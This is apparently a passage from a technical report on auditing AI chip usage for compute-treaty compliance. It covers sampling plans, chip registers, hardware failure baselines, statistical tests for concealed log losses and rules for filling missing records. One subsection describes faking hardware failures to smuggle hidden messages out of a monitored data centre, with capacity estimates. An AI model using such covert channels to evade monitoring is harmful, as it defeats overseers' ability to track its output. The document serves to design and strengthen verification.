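Shavit made these estimates in 2023, when ten million chips was a projection. Epoch AI now estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use a count of 20.2 million chips in *How to Catch a GPU*.

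The fleet can be counted in H100s because the formula depends only on the product of a and C, which is the fleet's combined speed. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s by Epoch AI's measure, so a million of them require about as many checks as 2.3 million H100s, although each check covers more computing power. Shavit's estimate was for ten million fast chips, equivalent to 30 million H100s, which is still larger than today's fleet.

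Thresholds vary much more. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which limit training compute, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table assumes the equivalent of 20 million H100s and otherwise uses Shavit's values.

| Run to detect | Checks a year worldwide | Inspectors, at 1,000 checks each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 million | 1,530 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 153,000 | 153 |
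| 10^26 FLOP | 15,300 | 15 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,500 | 2 |

The staffing estimates in the lower rows are too optimistic. A few inspectors who had to visit sites on every continent would spend most of their time travelling, so they couldn't each check 1,000 chips a year unless operators shipped the chips to them.

Individual operators also now use more than the 100,000 chips in the example. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s in 2025. With Shavit's values, finding a 10^26 FLOP run in a fleet of that size would take about 1,290 checks a year, or 106 a month. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers don't own the chips they use. An auditor checking one developer would have to sample chips at several cloud companies, and would need those companies' customer records to know which chips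 to sample.

### When evidence is missing or unevenly spread

Several problems reduce the chance that a check succeeds. The auditor can include most of them by multiplying:

q = share of chips in the run × chance of a record × chance that it survives × chance that inspectors can read and recognise it

The table shows how many checks are needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding the threshold run on the example site when one condition is changed at a time.

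| Condition | Success rate of one check | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 12.9% | 22 |
| 5% of chips are unreadable at random | 12.3% | 23 |
| Snapshot hashes survive for only 21 days | 11.4% | 25 |
| Operator altered every chip in the run, and inspectors notice half of the alterations | 6.4% | 45 |
| Chips are three times as fast | 4.3% | 69 |
| Four operators of the same size share the run equally | 3.2% | 92, or 23 per operator |

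The 25 checks assume that the run is still going when the inspectors arrive. If a run on the whole site lasts only 11.6 days, the log may have overwritten the evidence before the next visit, and checking all 100,000 chips would then reveal nothing. Random inspection dates help a little. If inspections come at unpredictable times, every 90 days on average, there is about a 31 per cent chance that one falls during the run or the 21 days after it. Checking more chips can't raise that chance, so the auditor needs more frequent inspections, more memory for the log, or uploaded hashes.

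*Unreadable chips.* Random failures add just one check to the auditor's work, but an operator could disable exactly the chips that took part in the run. The auditor would then find no forbidden snapshots in a sample of 200, but about 26 dead chips, which is a suspicious number. It must therefore count each unreadable chip as a result. If it just replaced dead chips with working ones, the operator could remove the whole run from the sample by breaking the chips. How many dead chips are suspicious depends on how often accelerators normally fail.

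A government could make several companies each contribute a small share of their chips to one run. If four companies with 100,000 chips each share the example run, each contributes about 3,200 chips. An auditor who checks 22 chips at only one company has a 51 per cent chance of finding a chip used in the run. With ten companies, the chance falls to 25 per cent. Shavit would treat all the operators as one large fleet and sample from all of them. This barely changes the number of checks at each company, but the auditor needs the right to inspect every company.

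Training programs usually occupy whole servers, so the 12,900 chips would fill about 1,610 of the site's 12,500 eight-chip servers. If the auditor picks individual chips at random, this grouping makes no difference and 22 checks are still enough. But it matters a lot if inspectors save time by checking every chip in a few servers. Checking all 24 chips in three servers gives only a 34 per cent chance of finding the run, because the eight chips in a server will usually have done the same work. The auditor would have to choose 22 servers, but could check one chip in each instead of all 176. Similarly, checking all 72 accelerators in a large modern rack is hardly better than checking one, unless the operator has spread the run thinly.

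### Plain, stratified and rolling samples

In a *plain* sample, every chip on the list is equally likely to be chosen. The method is easy to explain and to repeat from a public random number, and all the calculations so far are for plain samples. But a plain sample of 22 chips could by chance miss an entire building.

A *stratified* sample prevents this. The auditor divides the chips into groups, such as buildings, and checks some from each. Suppose the example site has four halls of 25,000 chips and the auditor checks six chips in each hall. If the run is spread evenly over the halls, these 24 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding it, the same as a plain sample. If the run is all in one hall, it uses more than half of that hall's chips, and the chance rises to nearly 99 per cent. As long as the number of checks in each group is proportional to the group's size, stratifying never makes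 detection less likely.

A site with old and new chips needs a different adjustment. Suppose half of the 100,000 chips are three times as fast as the others. An operator that trains only on the fast ones needs about 4,300 of them, and an auditor sampling all chips equally would have to check 69. If the auditor makes each fast chip three times as likely to be selected, 46 checks are enough. Each check's chance of finding a chip used in the run then equals the run's share of the site's total computing power, which the operator can't reduce by choosing faster chips.

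IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* applies a similar weighting to sites, so auditors visit those with more chips more often. IAPS estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within six months. That is 420 inspections in that time, so each visit has to account for many chips. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 per visit.

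Finding any single missing chip takes many more inspections than detecting that a large group is missing. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* estimates that 5,000 random inspections a year would give more than 90 per cent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on the scale of a supercomputer. By the basic rule, inspecting 5,000 individual chips gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip if 0.046 per cent of all chips are missing. Among ten million chips, that share is 4,600, which fits the article's description of thousands of chips running for weeks.

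With a *rolling* sample, inspectors would check about two chips a day instead of 200 every 90 days. They would reach one of the 12,900 chips after three or four days on average, early enough to question the operator before the run is complete. The evidence would still be thin, because only 39 per cent of the chips would have saved a snapshot after five days. Shavit suggests rolling samples, with a lower target for H, for auditors that want to stop a run instead of proving afterwards that it happened.

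In a rolling sample, chips that have been inspected must remain eligible for selection. If the auditor promised to inspect each chip or site at most once a year, an operator could move its forbidden work to those the auditor had already inspected. Inspection dates must also be unpredictable, which is why *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice inspections at random times, with random sampling of chips by their unique identifiers.

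A rolling sample, stratified by building and weighted by speed, seems best for a site with resident inspectors or a nearby office. If inspectors have to fly in, checking the whole sample during one visit on a random date makes more sense.

### Chips that are not on the list

These probabilities cover only chips on the auditor's list, so even checking every one of them would reveal nothing about a run on unregistered chips. Listed chips that are exempt from logging cause the same problem. If 5 per cent of the chips at the example site were exempt for research or climate modelling, those 5,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 231 days.

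Baker and colleagues therefore treat accounting for known data centres and ruling out hidden ones as separate tasks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that rules on running existing models need even better coverage than rules on training, because a model can run on relatively few chips. An auditor would have to monitor nearly every relevant cluster.

Existing lists of the world's chips have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but has located the facilities for only 15 per cent. Much of the rest is probably traceable, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s and someone gathered them in one place, they could reach the example threshold in little more than a day. The allegations of diverted or missing chips in Epoch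 AI's *Chip Smuggling* add up to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Most of these allegations have not been proven in court, and the amount actually smuggled may be higher or lower.

Searching for hidden sites works only if they are large. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. In the test they cite, an image-recognition program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. A site with the 12,900 chips needed for a 90-day run would be just large enough to find if the operator didn't try to hide it, but a site with the 3,200 chips needed for a year-long run would be too small.

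### What production and sales records add

Counting chips where they are made is much easier than finding them afterwards. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Shavit proposes counting the chips at the factory and holding each company in the supply chain responsible for any that disappear while in its possession. The auditor could then compare the number made with the number registered to find how many were missing, even without knowing where they were.

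The factory's records have to be trustworthy too. During testing, manufacturers typically burn into each processor an identifier that gives its batch, its silicon wafer and its position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the board without opening the package. The blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, assumes that TSMC has kept these identifiers and wants it to publish the top hash of a Merkle tree containing them. The hash would reveal no production figures, but an employee could not later delete smuggled chips from the database unnoticed. It would be most convincing if TSMC published it before any dispute about particular chips.

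Sales records show where the chips went next, but less reliably. Avellar and Grunewald describe how NVIDIA's chips pass through server makers and a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. Sellers can forge documents. US export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it has now. Only data centres with a special US authorisation have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A complete register of owners would also need cooperation from foreign governments and companies that re-export chips.

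An auditor with a trustworthy production record could test the register in the opposite direction, by drawing identifiers at random from the factory's list and asking to see those chips, wherever they were. If it found all 299 chips in a sample of 299, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of all chips were missing. But 1 per cent of 20 million is 200,000 chips, enough for a threshold run in six days. To rule out a hidden group of 12,900, the auditor would have to trace about 4,600 chips without a failure. Some traces would certainly fail, because owners scrap, lose and resell chips without telling anyone, and the auditor would have to investigate each case.

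## Telling hardware failure from concealment when records are missing

Accelerators break down often enough that an auditor who checks a few hundred of them will usually find some without readable records. Most of these chips will have failed, but a covert operator could hide deliberate losses among the genuine failures. The auditor has to work out whether more records are missing than ordinary failures would explain, and whether each loss left the traces that a real failure leaves.

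### Innocent causes and their traces

| Cause | What happens to the record | Traces an auditor can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Dead chip | The log stops and the chip can't sign a reply | Earlier error codes, a chip that won't start in a known good server, links to neighbouring chips that dropped at the same moment |
| Failed memory on the board | The chip works, but its log is damaged | Failed checksums, valid attestation from the same chip |
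| Firmware update | Many chips have a short gap at the same time | A new version number in the attestation, a matching release from the manufacturer |
| Network outage | Uploads stop, then arrive late | Unbroken serial numbers in the late records, the same gap on every chip behind one switch |
| Return for repair | The chip is absent | The manufacturer's receipt, a replacement chip in the same slot |
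| Decommissioning | The chip is absent | A final signed log, sale or scrap papers, an entry in the chip register |

A network outage is the easiest cause to confirm. Firmware updates are routine. Firmware and system software upgrades interrupted the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model at least once a day, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Some records will go missing even though nothing is wrong with the accelerator. At Meta, a firmware bug switched some servers' solid-state disks to read-only mode. An accelerator in such a server could have kept computing while its usage records went unsaved. Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years. None came from an accelerator fault, and one followed a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

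### How often training stops

Most failure data come from developers who want to know how often a training run will stop. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or one per 51,000 chip-hours. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems and 58.7 per cent to the accelerators. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 30.1 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to faults in the processors and the links between them, and 17.2 per cent to faults in their high-bandwidth memory. At the same rate, the example site would have about 47 unexpected interruptions a day and nearly 4,300 between inspections.

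The rate and causes of interruptions change over time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Meta job with about 32,000 chips, which had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Memory faults had become the main cause, at 22.9 per cent. Faulty computation, once the main cause, had fallen to 7.4 per cent after Meta fixed particular faults and removed misbehaving chips.

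*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, covers 504 of NVIDIA's newer B200 accelerators in a Korean cluster. Over 55 days, Lablup recorded 21 failures, 13 of them in the accelerators' hardware. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) covers 11 months on two Meta clusters with roughly 24,000 of the older A100s in total. On one of these clusters, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days.

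The table converts these figures to hours of chip operation per event, assuming eight chips in each of Meta's servers.

| Source | Fleet | Period | Chip-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | 51,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 chips | Not stated | 83,000 |
| Lablup, all failures | 504 B200s | 55 days | 32,000 |
| Lablup, accelerator hardware only | 504 B200s | 55 days | 51,000 |
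| *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* | One of two A100 clusters | 11 months | 11,000 to 77,000 |

At these rates, the example site would have between 29 and about 220 incidents a day, so the earlier assumption that one chip in a thousand restarts each day, or 100 chips across the site, is plausible.

The studies don't all count the same thing. ByteDance's incident list, in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), covers 778,135 training jobs over three months. Much of the list consists of software errors, full disks and deliberate restarts to change the code. Only 76 incidents, 0.1 per cent of the total, involved an unavailable accelerator. The same symptom can also have different causes. In one month, ByteDance traced 62 illegal memory accesses in its larger jobs, 41 to users' code and 21 to the infrastructure. An auditor who took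 every reported "GPU error" as a broken chip would set the baseline failure rate far too high, and an operator could then hide losses within it.

### How often a chip or its log is lost for good

An interruption normally leaves a log in flash memory intact, so the auditor mainly needs to know how often a chip dies, disappears or permanently loses its log.

Many failures are far less serious than that. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and another study, of 256 chips, in which it resolved 73 per cent. Many other failures can be fixed just by resetting the chip or rebooting its server.

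*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 accelerators on the Delta supercomputer over 855 days. The average server was available 99.5 per cent of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day, but one incident took 23 hours to clear. A day-long gap in the records can therefore have an innocent cause, and the chip will still have its log afterwards.

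Figures for permanent loss are scarce. At the yearly replacement rate of 0.45 per cent cited earlier for A100s and H100s, the example site would replace about 110 chips between inspections, compared with nearly 4,300 interruptions at Llama 3's rate. Lablup describes one replacement among its 504 accelerators, which is too few to calculate a rate.

The largest data set comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses the first failure of each of 19,319 GPUs. It counts 3,093 serious memory errors and 1,127 cases in which the server lost contact with the GPU. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) reports that both were signs of failing resistors on the board and often led to replacement. Together they affected 22 per cent of the GPUs, or roughly 3 per cent a year. At that rate, about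 800 chips would be affected between inspections on the example site, but Titan's GPUs were several generations older and had the resistor weakness.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher figures from IBM, which reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month. Many of these failures needed vendor repair, but the figures don't separate repaired parts from scrapped ones.

Accelerators don't yet keep usage logs, so nobody appears to have published how often such logs become unreadable. The closest substitute would be the corruption rate of the InfoROM, the small permanent store on NVIDIA's boards, but that also seems to be unpublished.

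A public supercomputer could supply the missing baseline by running logging firmware and publishing how many logs survived. This is feasible, since researchers reconstructed the lifetimes of the Titan supercomputer's GPUs from serial numbers, locations, regular inventories and failure logs (*The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations*, 2025). But the machine would need about 9,500 chips to measure a loss rate of 1 per cent to within 0.2 percentage points, even if the chips fail independently. A machine the size of Delta could only narrow the rate to between about 0.4 and 1.6 per cent.

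### A test for excess losses

Suppose the auditor and the operator agree that 1 per cent of chips will lose their logs between inspections. This is generous compared with the replacement rates above, which come to about 0.1 per cent for the A100s and H100s and 0.8 per cent for Titan. The auditor checks 300 randomly chosen chips and expects to find about three unreadable logs. If chips fail independently, the probability of finding exactly k is

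P(k) = C(300, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(300−k)

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k chips from 300. Adding up the probabilities for all larger values of k gives the chance of finding at least a certain number.

| Unreadable logs among 300 chips | Chance if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|
| 6 or more | 8.3% |
| 7 or more | 3.3% |
| 8 or more | 1.1% |
| 9 or more | 0.4% |
| 10 or more | 0.1% |

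An auditor might investigate further at nine, though this would still produce some false alarms. With 100 honest sites, each inspected four times a year, between one and two inspections a year would reach nine by chance.

The test easily detects crude concealment. If an operator had destroyed the logs of all 12,900 chips in a 90-day run, the sample would contain about 41 unreadable logs. If the run were spread over a year on 3,200 chips, the sample would contain 12 or 13 unreadable logs on average, and each of the four inspections would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding nine or more.

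Uploaded hashes would let the auditor count missing logs across the whole site instead of in a sample. The auditor would then expect 1,000 missing logs, and 1,100 or more would occur by chance only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But the agreed rate would have to be very accurate. If honest operators actually lose 1.2 per cent of their logs, nearly all of them would exceed 1,100 and fail the test.

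### Why clustered failures break the test

The calculation assumes that chips fail independently of one another, which they rarely do. According to recent studies cited in *AIReSim* (2026), systematic failures, which have a lasting cause such as a defective part, are orders of magnitude more frequent than random ones. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. In Lablup's 63-server cluster, one server had three of the ten failures that came with an error code.

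Failure rates also vary with a GPU's position, age and model. On Titan, GPUs in the top cage of a cabinet were less likely to survive than those in the bottom cage, and researchers have linked GPU failures on Titan to how well heat dissipated. Titan's older batch of GPUs had so many more recorded failures than the newer one that *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyses only the older batch. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes training language models on a brand-new cluster, gives the cluster's newness as a reason to expect more faulty GPUs. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

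Clustered failures cause the most false alarms when inspectors check whole servers to save time. Suppose a fault always disables all eight chips in a server, and inspectors check 38 complete servers, or 304 chips. They still expect about three unreadable logs, but the logs now fail in groups of eight. Two failed servers are enough to exceed the limit of nine, and this happens by chance 5.5 per cent of the time, about 15 times the rate expected under the simple test.

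Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of chips checked, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how strongly failures within a group are correlated, from 0 for independent chips to 1 for groups that always fail as a whole. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. For 300 chips checked in racks of 72, with ρ at 0.1, it is about 37.

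Choosing chips individually from across the site largely avoids the problem when a server or rack fails, but not in larger accidents. If a cooling failure destroyed 2,500 chips in one hall, an honest operator would have about a 70 per cent chance of failing the test.

The auditor can count such accidents by incident instead of by chip, so that the cooling failure counts once. This is fair only if evidence from outside the operator's control confirms the incident. Otherwise, an operator could explain thousands of missing logs by inventing one flood. The auditor should also set separate expected rates for each chip model, age group and type of cooling.

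Even then, the rate will change from one interval to the next. On one of Meta's clusters, a driver bug, a newly added health check and a few servers with bad network links each raised the failure rate for a time. Suppose the loss rate follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for varying rates, with a mean of 1 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The chance of nine or more unreadable logs in the sample then rises from 0.4 to 4.6 per cent. The auditor would have to raise the limit to 15 to bring the chance down to about 0.3 per cent.

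Moving the limit to allow for a poor baseline helps a patient cheat, because slow runs become harder to detect. The year-long run on 3,200 chips would have about a 27 per cent chance of triggering an alarm at any one inspection, down from 88 per cent.

The auditor can rely less on the baseline by looking at which chips lost their logs. Suppose 1,000 logs are missing across the site, and one declared job used 12,900 of the 100,000 chips. If the losses are unrelated to the job, about 129 of them should be on its chips. If the number is higher, the auditor can randomly reassign the losses thousands of times among chips of the same model, age and hall, and count how often the job's chips get at least as many. Heavy work may wear out chips, so the auditor should also match chips by how hard they worked.

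### Faked failures as a way to send messages

Cankaya and colleagues consider faked failures as a way to send a hidden message. Their devices hash everything that leaves a data centre, but an operator could still encode the message by interrupting a chatbot's answer at a chosen point and blaming the hardware. If an answer can have up to 8,000 tokens, the stopping point can carry at most 13 bits, since 2^13 is about 8,000.

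One estimate is based on the Llama 3 rate of about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have 96 failures a day, enough to carry roughly 1,000 bits of hidden data a day. Sending a stolen 1 TB model this way would take more than 17 million years. The more realistic danger is a short message, such as the result of a secret computation.

Cankaya and colleagues propose screening the hashed traffic for suspicious failure rates. If the baseline is exactly known and failures are independent, a 10 per cent increase over 96 failures a day would stand out after about nine days. But the figure of 1,000 bits is for a channel that adds no failures, so screening would limit the channel without closing it. The baseline is also rough, because it comes from Llama 3's training run and they found no comparable data on chips serving users.

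They also suggest that the device at the data centre's boundary could add fake failures that outsiders couldn't tell from real ones, making hidden messages harder to read. The technique would not suit usage records, because the auditor would be creating more of the gaps it has to explain.

### Evidence about a particular chip

An auditor can use the statistics to detect that too many logs are missing, but not to identify which losses were deliberate. That requires evidence about each chip, preferably from sources that the operator couldn't change afterwards.

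A failing chip may leave a history of memory errors. The number of automatic memory repairs on one of Lablup's accelerators rose slowly at first and then very quickly, reaching 254. The accelerator never produced an error code, and the operators replaced it when its server could no longer detect it. An auditor who had received the repair counts as they rose would have good reason to believe that the chip had really failed. Fleet Intelligence already collects such counts, but they are unsigned.

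A clean history proves much less. Lablup examined 751 measurements and found none that gave a consistent signal across different types of failure. In many cases, the first sign of trouble appeared at the moment of failure.

Error codes have similar limits. When an NVIDIA accelerator fails, its driver often writes a numbered code to the server's system log. But three of the 13 hardware failures in Lablup's cluster produced no code. Of the failures that made a GPU inaccessible on Meta's two research clusters, 57 per cent on one cluster and 37 per cent on the other came without the expected code. The operator also controls the system log, so a code is convincing only if it reached the auditor before any dispute began.

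Repair papers are better evidence because they come from another company. The manufacturer can confirm the serial number, the date it received the chip and the fault it found. It can also tell the auditor how many chips the operator returned in total. An operator that reported 900 dead chips but sent back 100 would have to produce the other 800.

The expected repair time depends on the site. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of early-production accelerators where the average time to return a faulty server to use fell from 56 hours to 5 within six months. Those averages assume replacements were always available, but actual repair times depended mostly on the outside servicing schedule. An absence of several days could therefore be normal at a new site.

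The chip itself should still exist for inspectors to examine. A missing chip with no return papers is more suspicious than a dead one.

One of the best checks is to compare a chip's reported failure with the records of neighbouring chips. Accelerators in the same server exchange data constantly, and each end of a link can count the data sent, the errors and the times the link went down. If an operator reports that a chip failed on Tuesday, but its neighbours were still exchanging data with it on Thursday, the operator's account is wrong. For this check to be reliable, the firmware would have to sign the link counters.

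A real failure should also show up in the records of the job's other chips, because in ordinary large-scale training one dead chip stops all the others. Lablup's cluster took 33 minutes on average just to load the saved model after a restart, so the hourly records of hundreds of healthy chips would show a dip. If the other chips carried on without a pause, the operator would have to explain why. This sign will become weaker as training software improves. For example, the method of Salpekar and colleagues restarts only the group of chips that contains the failed one while the other groups keep training.

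A site's total electricity readings help only with large gaps in the records. Nobody would notice the 6 kilowatts that nine H100s draw, but if the operator says 12,900 chips were switched off, the site's consumption should have dropped noticeably. Meters on individual racks would reveal smaller differences.

Finally, the auditor should plot the gaps over time. Real failures occur throughout the year, so a sudden increase after an inspection is announced needs an explanation. So does a set of gaps that starts and ends with one customer's job. Either pattern can be innocent, since operators may do maintenance before an inspection, and a new program may expose a hardware fault that others did not.

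### Combining two signs

Suppose one of the unreadable chips in the sample shows two suspicious signs. It produced no error code before its record stopped, and the record stopped in the week before an announced inspection. *Bayes' rule* shows how much these signs should change the auditor's opinion:

new odds of concealment = old odds × ratio for the first sign × ratio for the second sign

Each ratio compares how often the sign occurs when someone has hidden a record with how often it occurs when a chip has failed.

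| Sign | If the record was hidden | If the chip failed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error code | 80% (assumed) | 23% (3 of Lablup's 13 failures) | 3.5 |
| Record stopped in the last 7 of 90 days | 50% (assumed) | 7.8% (7 divided by 90) | 6.4 |

If the auditor believed before seeing these signs that one in 100 unreadable logs resulted from concealment, the odds were 1 to 99. Together, the signs multiply those odds by about 22, giving 22 to 99, or an 18 per cent probability of concealment. The chip probably failed, but the auditor now has much more reason to investigate.

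The probability of concealment depends heavily on the auditor's starting belief. If the auditor had initially thought that one unreadable log in ten was made so deliberately, perhaps because the sample contained far too many of them, the same signs would raise the probability to 71 per cent. There is also little evidence for the ratios. Three failures out of 13 are compatible with a true rate of 5 to 54 per cent. That uncertainty alone would change the 18 per cent to between 9 and 51 per cent.

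Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two signs are independent when a chip has failed. They may not be, because an honest operator might update firmware and remove doubtful chips shortly before an inspection, leaving gaps without error codes in the last week. If 30 per cent of innocent losses without a code fall in that week, the second ratio drops from 6.4 to 1.7, and the probability of concealment is only about 5.5 per cent.

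For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't count two error reports as separate evidence when they usually have the same cause. On two of Meta's research clusters, 43 and 63 per cent of failures in the connection between a GPU and its server came with the error code for a GPU that had lost contact with the server. Titan's two main types of failure were also highly correlated, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

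If nine unreadable chips show the same two signs, the auditor also can't multiply the odds by 22 for each chip. A single firmware update could explain all nine, so together they may be little more evidence than one chip.

The auditor can learn more from evidence the operator doesn't control. Suppose the manufacturer has no record of the chip's return, and that this is true in 90 per cent of cases of concealment but only 20 per cent of real failures. The odds of concealment rise by another factor of 4.5, which takes the probability from 18 to about 50 per cent.

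## Deciding what a missing record counts for

After weighing the evidence about a dead chip, an auditor may still think there is a 50 per cent chance that the operator hid something. The auditor must still enter a figure for that chip's work in the site's accounts. Operators can gain by losing records if the figure is too low, but ordinary breakdowns will make honest operators look guilty if it is too high.

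### Four ways to fill a gap

The simplest rule is to leave chips without records out of the accounts. An honest operator would then have no reason to pay for reliable logging, and a dishonest one could remove a forbidden run from the accounts by destroying its records.

US air-quality monitoring suggests that people exploit gaps in monitoring. Local governments often run the monitors that show whether their own areas meet federal limits. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped recording on days when the local government had issued a pollution alert. A monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. These statistical patterns don't prove intent at any one monitor. Zou (2021), in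 *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study places where monitoring followed a known schedule of one day in six, and found significantly worse air on the unmonitored days.

The auditor could assume that a chip with missing records did the same work as its neighbours. This is fair to an honest operator whose chip lost a few hours of records, but it can let a dishonest one hide a whole training run. Suppose 12,900 chips train a forbidden model for 90 days while the rest of the example site serves customers at half speed. If the operator destroys the 12,900 logs, the auditor will enter 5 × 10^25 FLOP of permitted customer service in place of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

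A much stricter approach is to assume that every chip with missing records spent the whole gap at full speed on an undeclared run. Honest operators lose nothing as long as their total usage stays below an agreed limit, and they have a reason to look after their logs. A dishonest operator can't lower its total by destroying records, because no record could show more work than the assumed maximum. It might still destroy records that prove a forbidden run if the penalty for exceeding the limit is much smaller than the penalty for the run.

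The auditor could also treat every gap as a violation. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, an honest operator of the example site would then commit about 450 violations a year. No regulator could punish such an ordinary event heavily, and a light fine would let operators pay to conceal a run. At $1,000 per missing log, hiding the run on 12,900 chips would cost $12.9 million, compared with about $56 million to rent those chips for 90 days at $2 an hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100.

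A mixture of these rules seems best. The auditor can fill gaps of less than a day from neighbouring chips if signed records exist on both sides of the gap, and assume that chips ran at full speed during longer gaps. It can count a violation only when an operator fails to do something it can always do, such as reporting a dead chip and keeping it. The total time lost to short gaps also needs a cap. If 100 chips a day each lose an hour of records, the total after 90 days is only 375 chip-days. But if every chip on the site lost six hours of records a night, 46 nights of gaps could hide a forbidden run.

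### Deriving the loss allowance

If 1 per cent of the example site's chips have no records for 90 days, 90,000 chip-days are missing. At full speed, those chips could have performed 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 8 per cent of the threshold. The operator would have to lose the records of about 12.9 per cent of its chips to hide a complete run in one inspection interval.

A limit of 1 per cent on missing records may not be safe, because small gaps add up. An operator can pause a training run and resume it in the next interval, or split it among several sites. Training across distant sites is slower, but an auditor can't rule it out without the records.

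| Where 1% of chips have no records | Missing chip-days in 90 days | Time needed to hide a threshold run |
|---|---|---|
| The example site | 90,000 | 3.2 years |
| Four such sites | 360,000 | 289 days |
| Thirteen such sites, under one or several operators | 1.17 million | 89 days |
| An operator with 1.7 million chips | 1.53 million | 68 days |

A fixed percentage is thus far too generous to large operators. The auditor should set the loss allowance in chip-days and derive it from the threshold:

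loss allowance = (threshold / daily work of one chip) × share for missing records / (intervals × sites)

The first part is the 1.16 million chip-days of a threshold run. The auditor can't allow all of these for missing records, because an operator may also hide work on exempt chips or in false declarations. Suppose it allows half. A run of 360 days is four intervals long but can touch five if it starts between inspections, so the auditor divides that half by five. For a single site, this gives about 116,000 chip-days per interval, equivalent to missing the records of 1.3 per cent of the chips for the whole interval. If four sites could share a run, each gets 29,000 chip-days per interval, or 0.3 per cent.

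An honest operator could meet either limit if few logs disappear. The roughly 110 chips that the example site replaces in an interval account for at most 9,900 chip-days of records. At the Titan supercomputer's failure rate, the figure would be about 72,000, which is within the limit for one site but not the limit for four. An operator that stored records only in memory that needs constant power would exceed both limits, since ordinary restarts could erase 390,000 chip-days of records.

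The auditor could keep a running total of unexplained chip-days over the last 360 days, with a limit of 579,000, instead of setting a fixed allowance per interval. An operator could then have many unexplained chip-days in one quarter without breaking the rule. But an operator could still hide a threshold run by spreading it over two years and using the full allowance each year. To prevent this, the period covered by the total has to be at least as long as the longest run the auditor wants to rule out.

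The result also depends on the hardware and the counting rule. Chips three times as fast would cut the allowance to a third. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts the higher of the actual operations and their 16-bit equivalent. A missing H100 could have been doing 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed. Under that rule, if 1 per cent of chips were missing, they could hide computation equal to about 16 per cent of the threshold.

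The draft's limits leave almost no room for missing records. Its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for training equals only 11,600 chip-days. The 110 ordinary chip replacements at the example site could leave 9,900 chip-days unexplained, enough to hide most of a forbidden run. The ceiling for further training of an existing model is 10^23 FLOP, and 13 missing chips could reach it in 90 days. An auditor could check compliance with these limits only by shortening each gap in the records. If chips upload their usage records and an inspector confirms every dead chip within a week, the same replacements leave about 770 chip-days unexplained.

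### How US emissions rules fill gaps

US power plants have to measure their sulphur dioxide continuously, and the law prescribes what they must report when a monitor fails. The federal regulation *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* (eCFR) makes the substitute values less favourable to the plant as more data go missing.

| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Long gap |
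|---|---|---|
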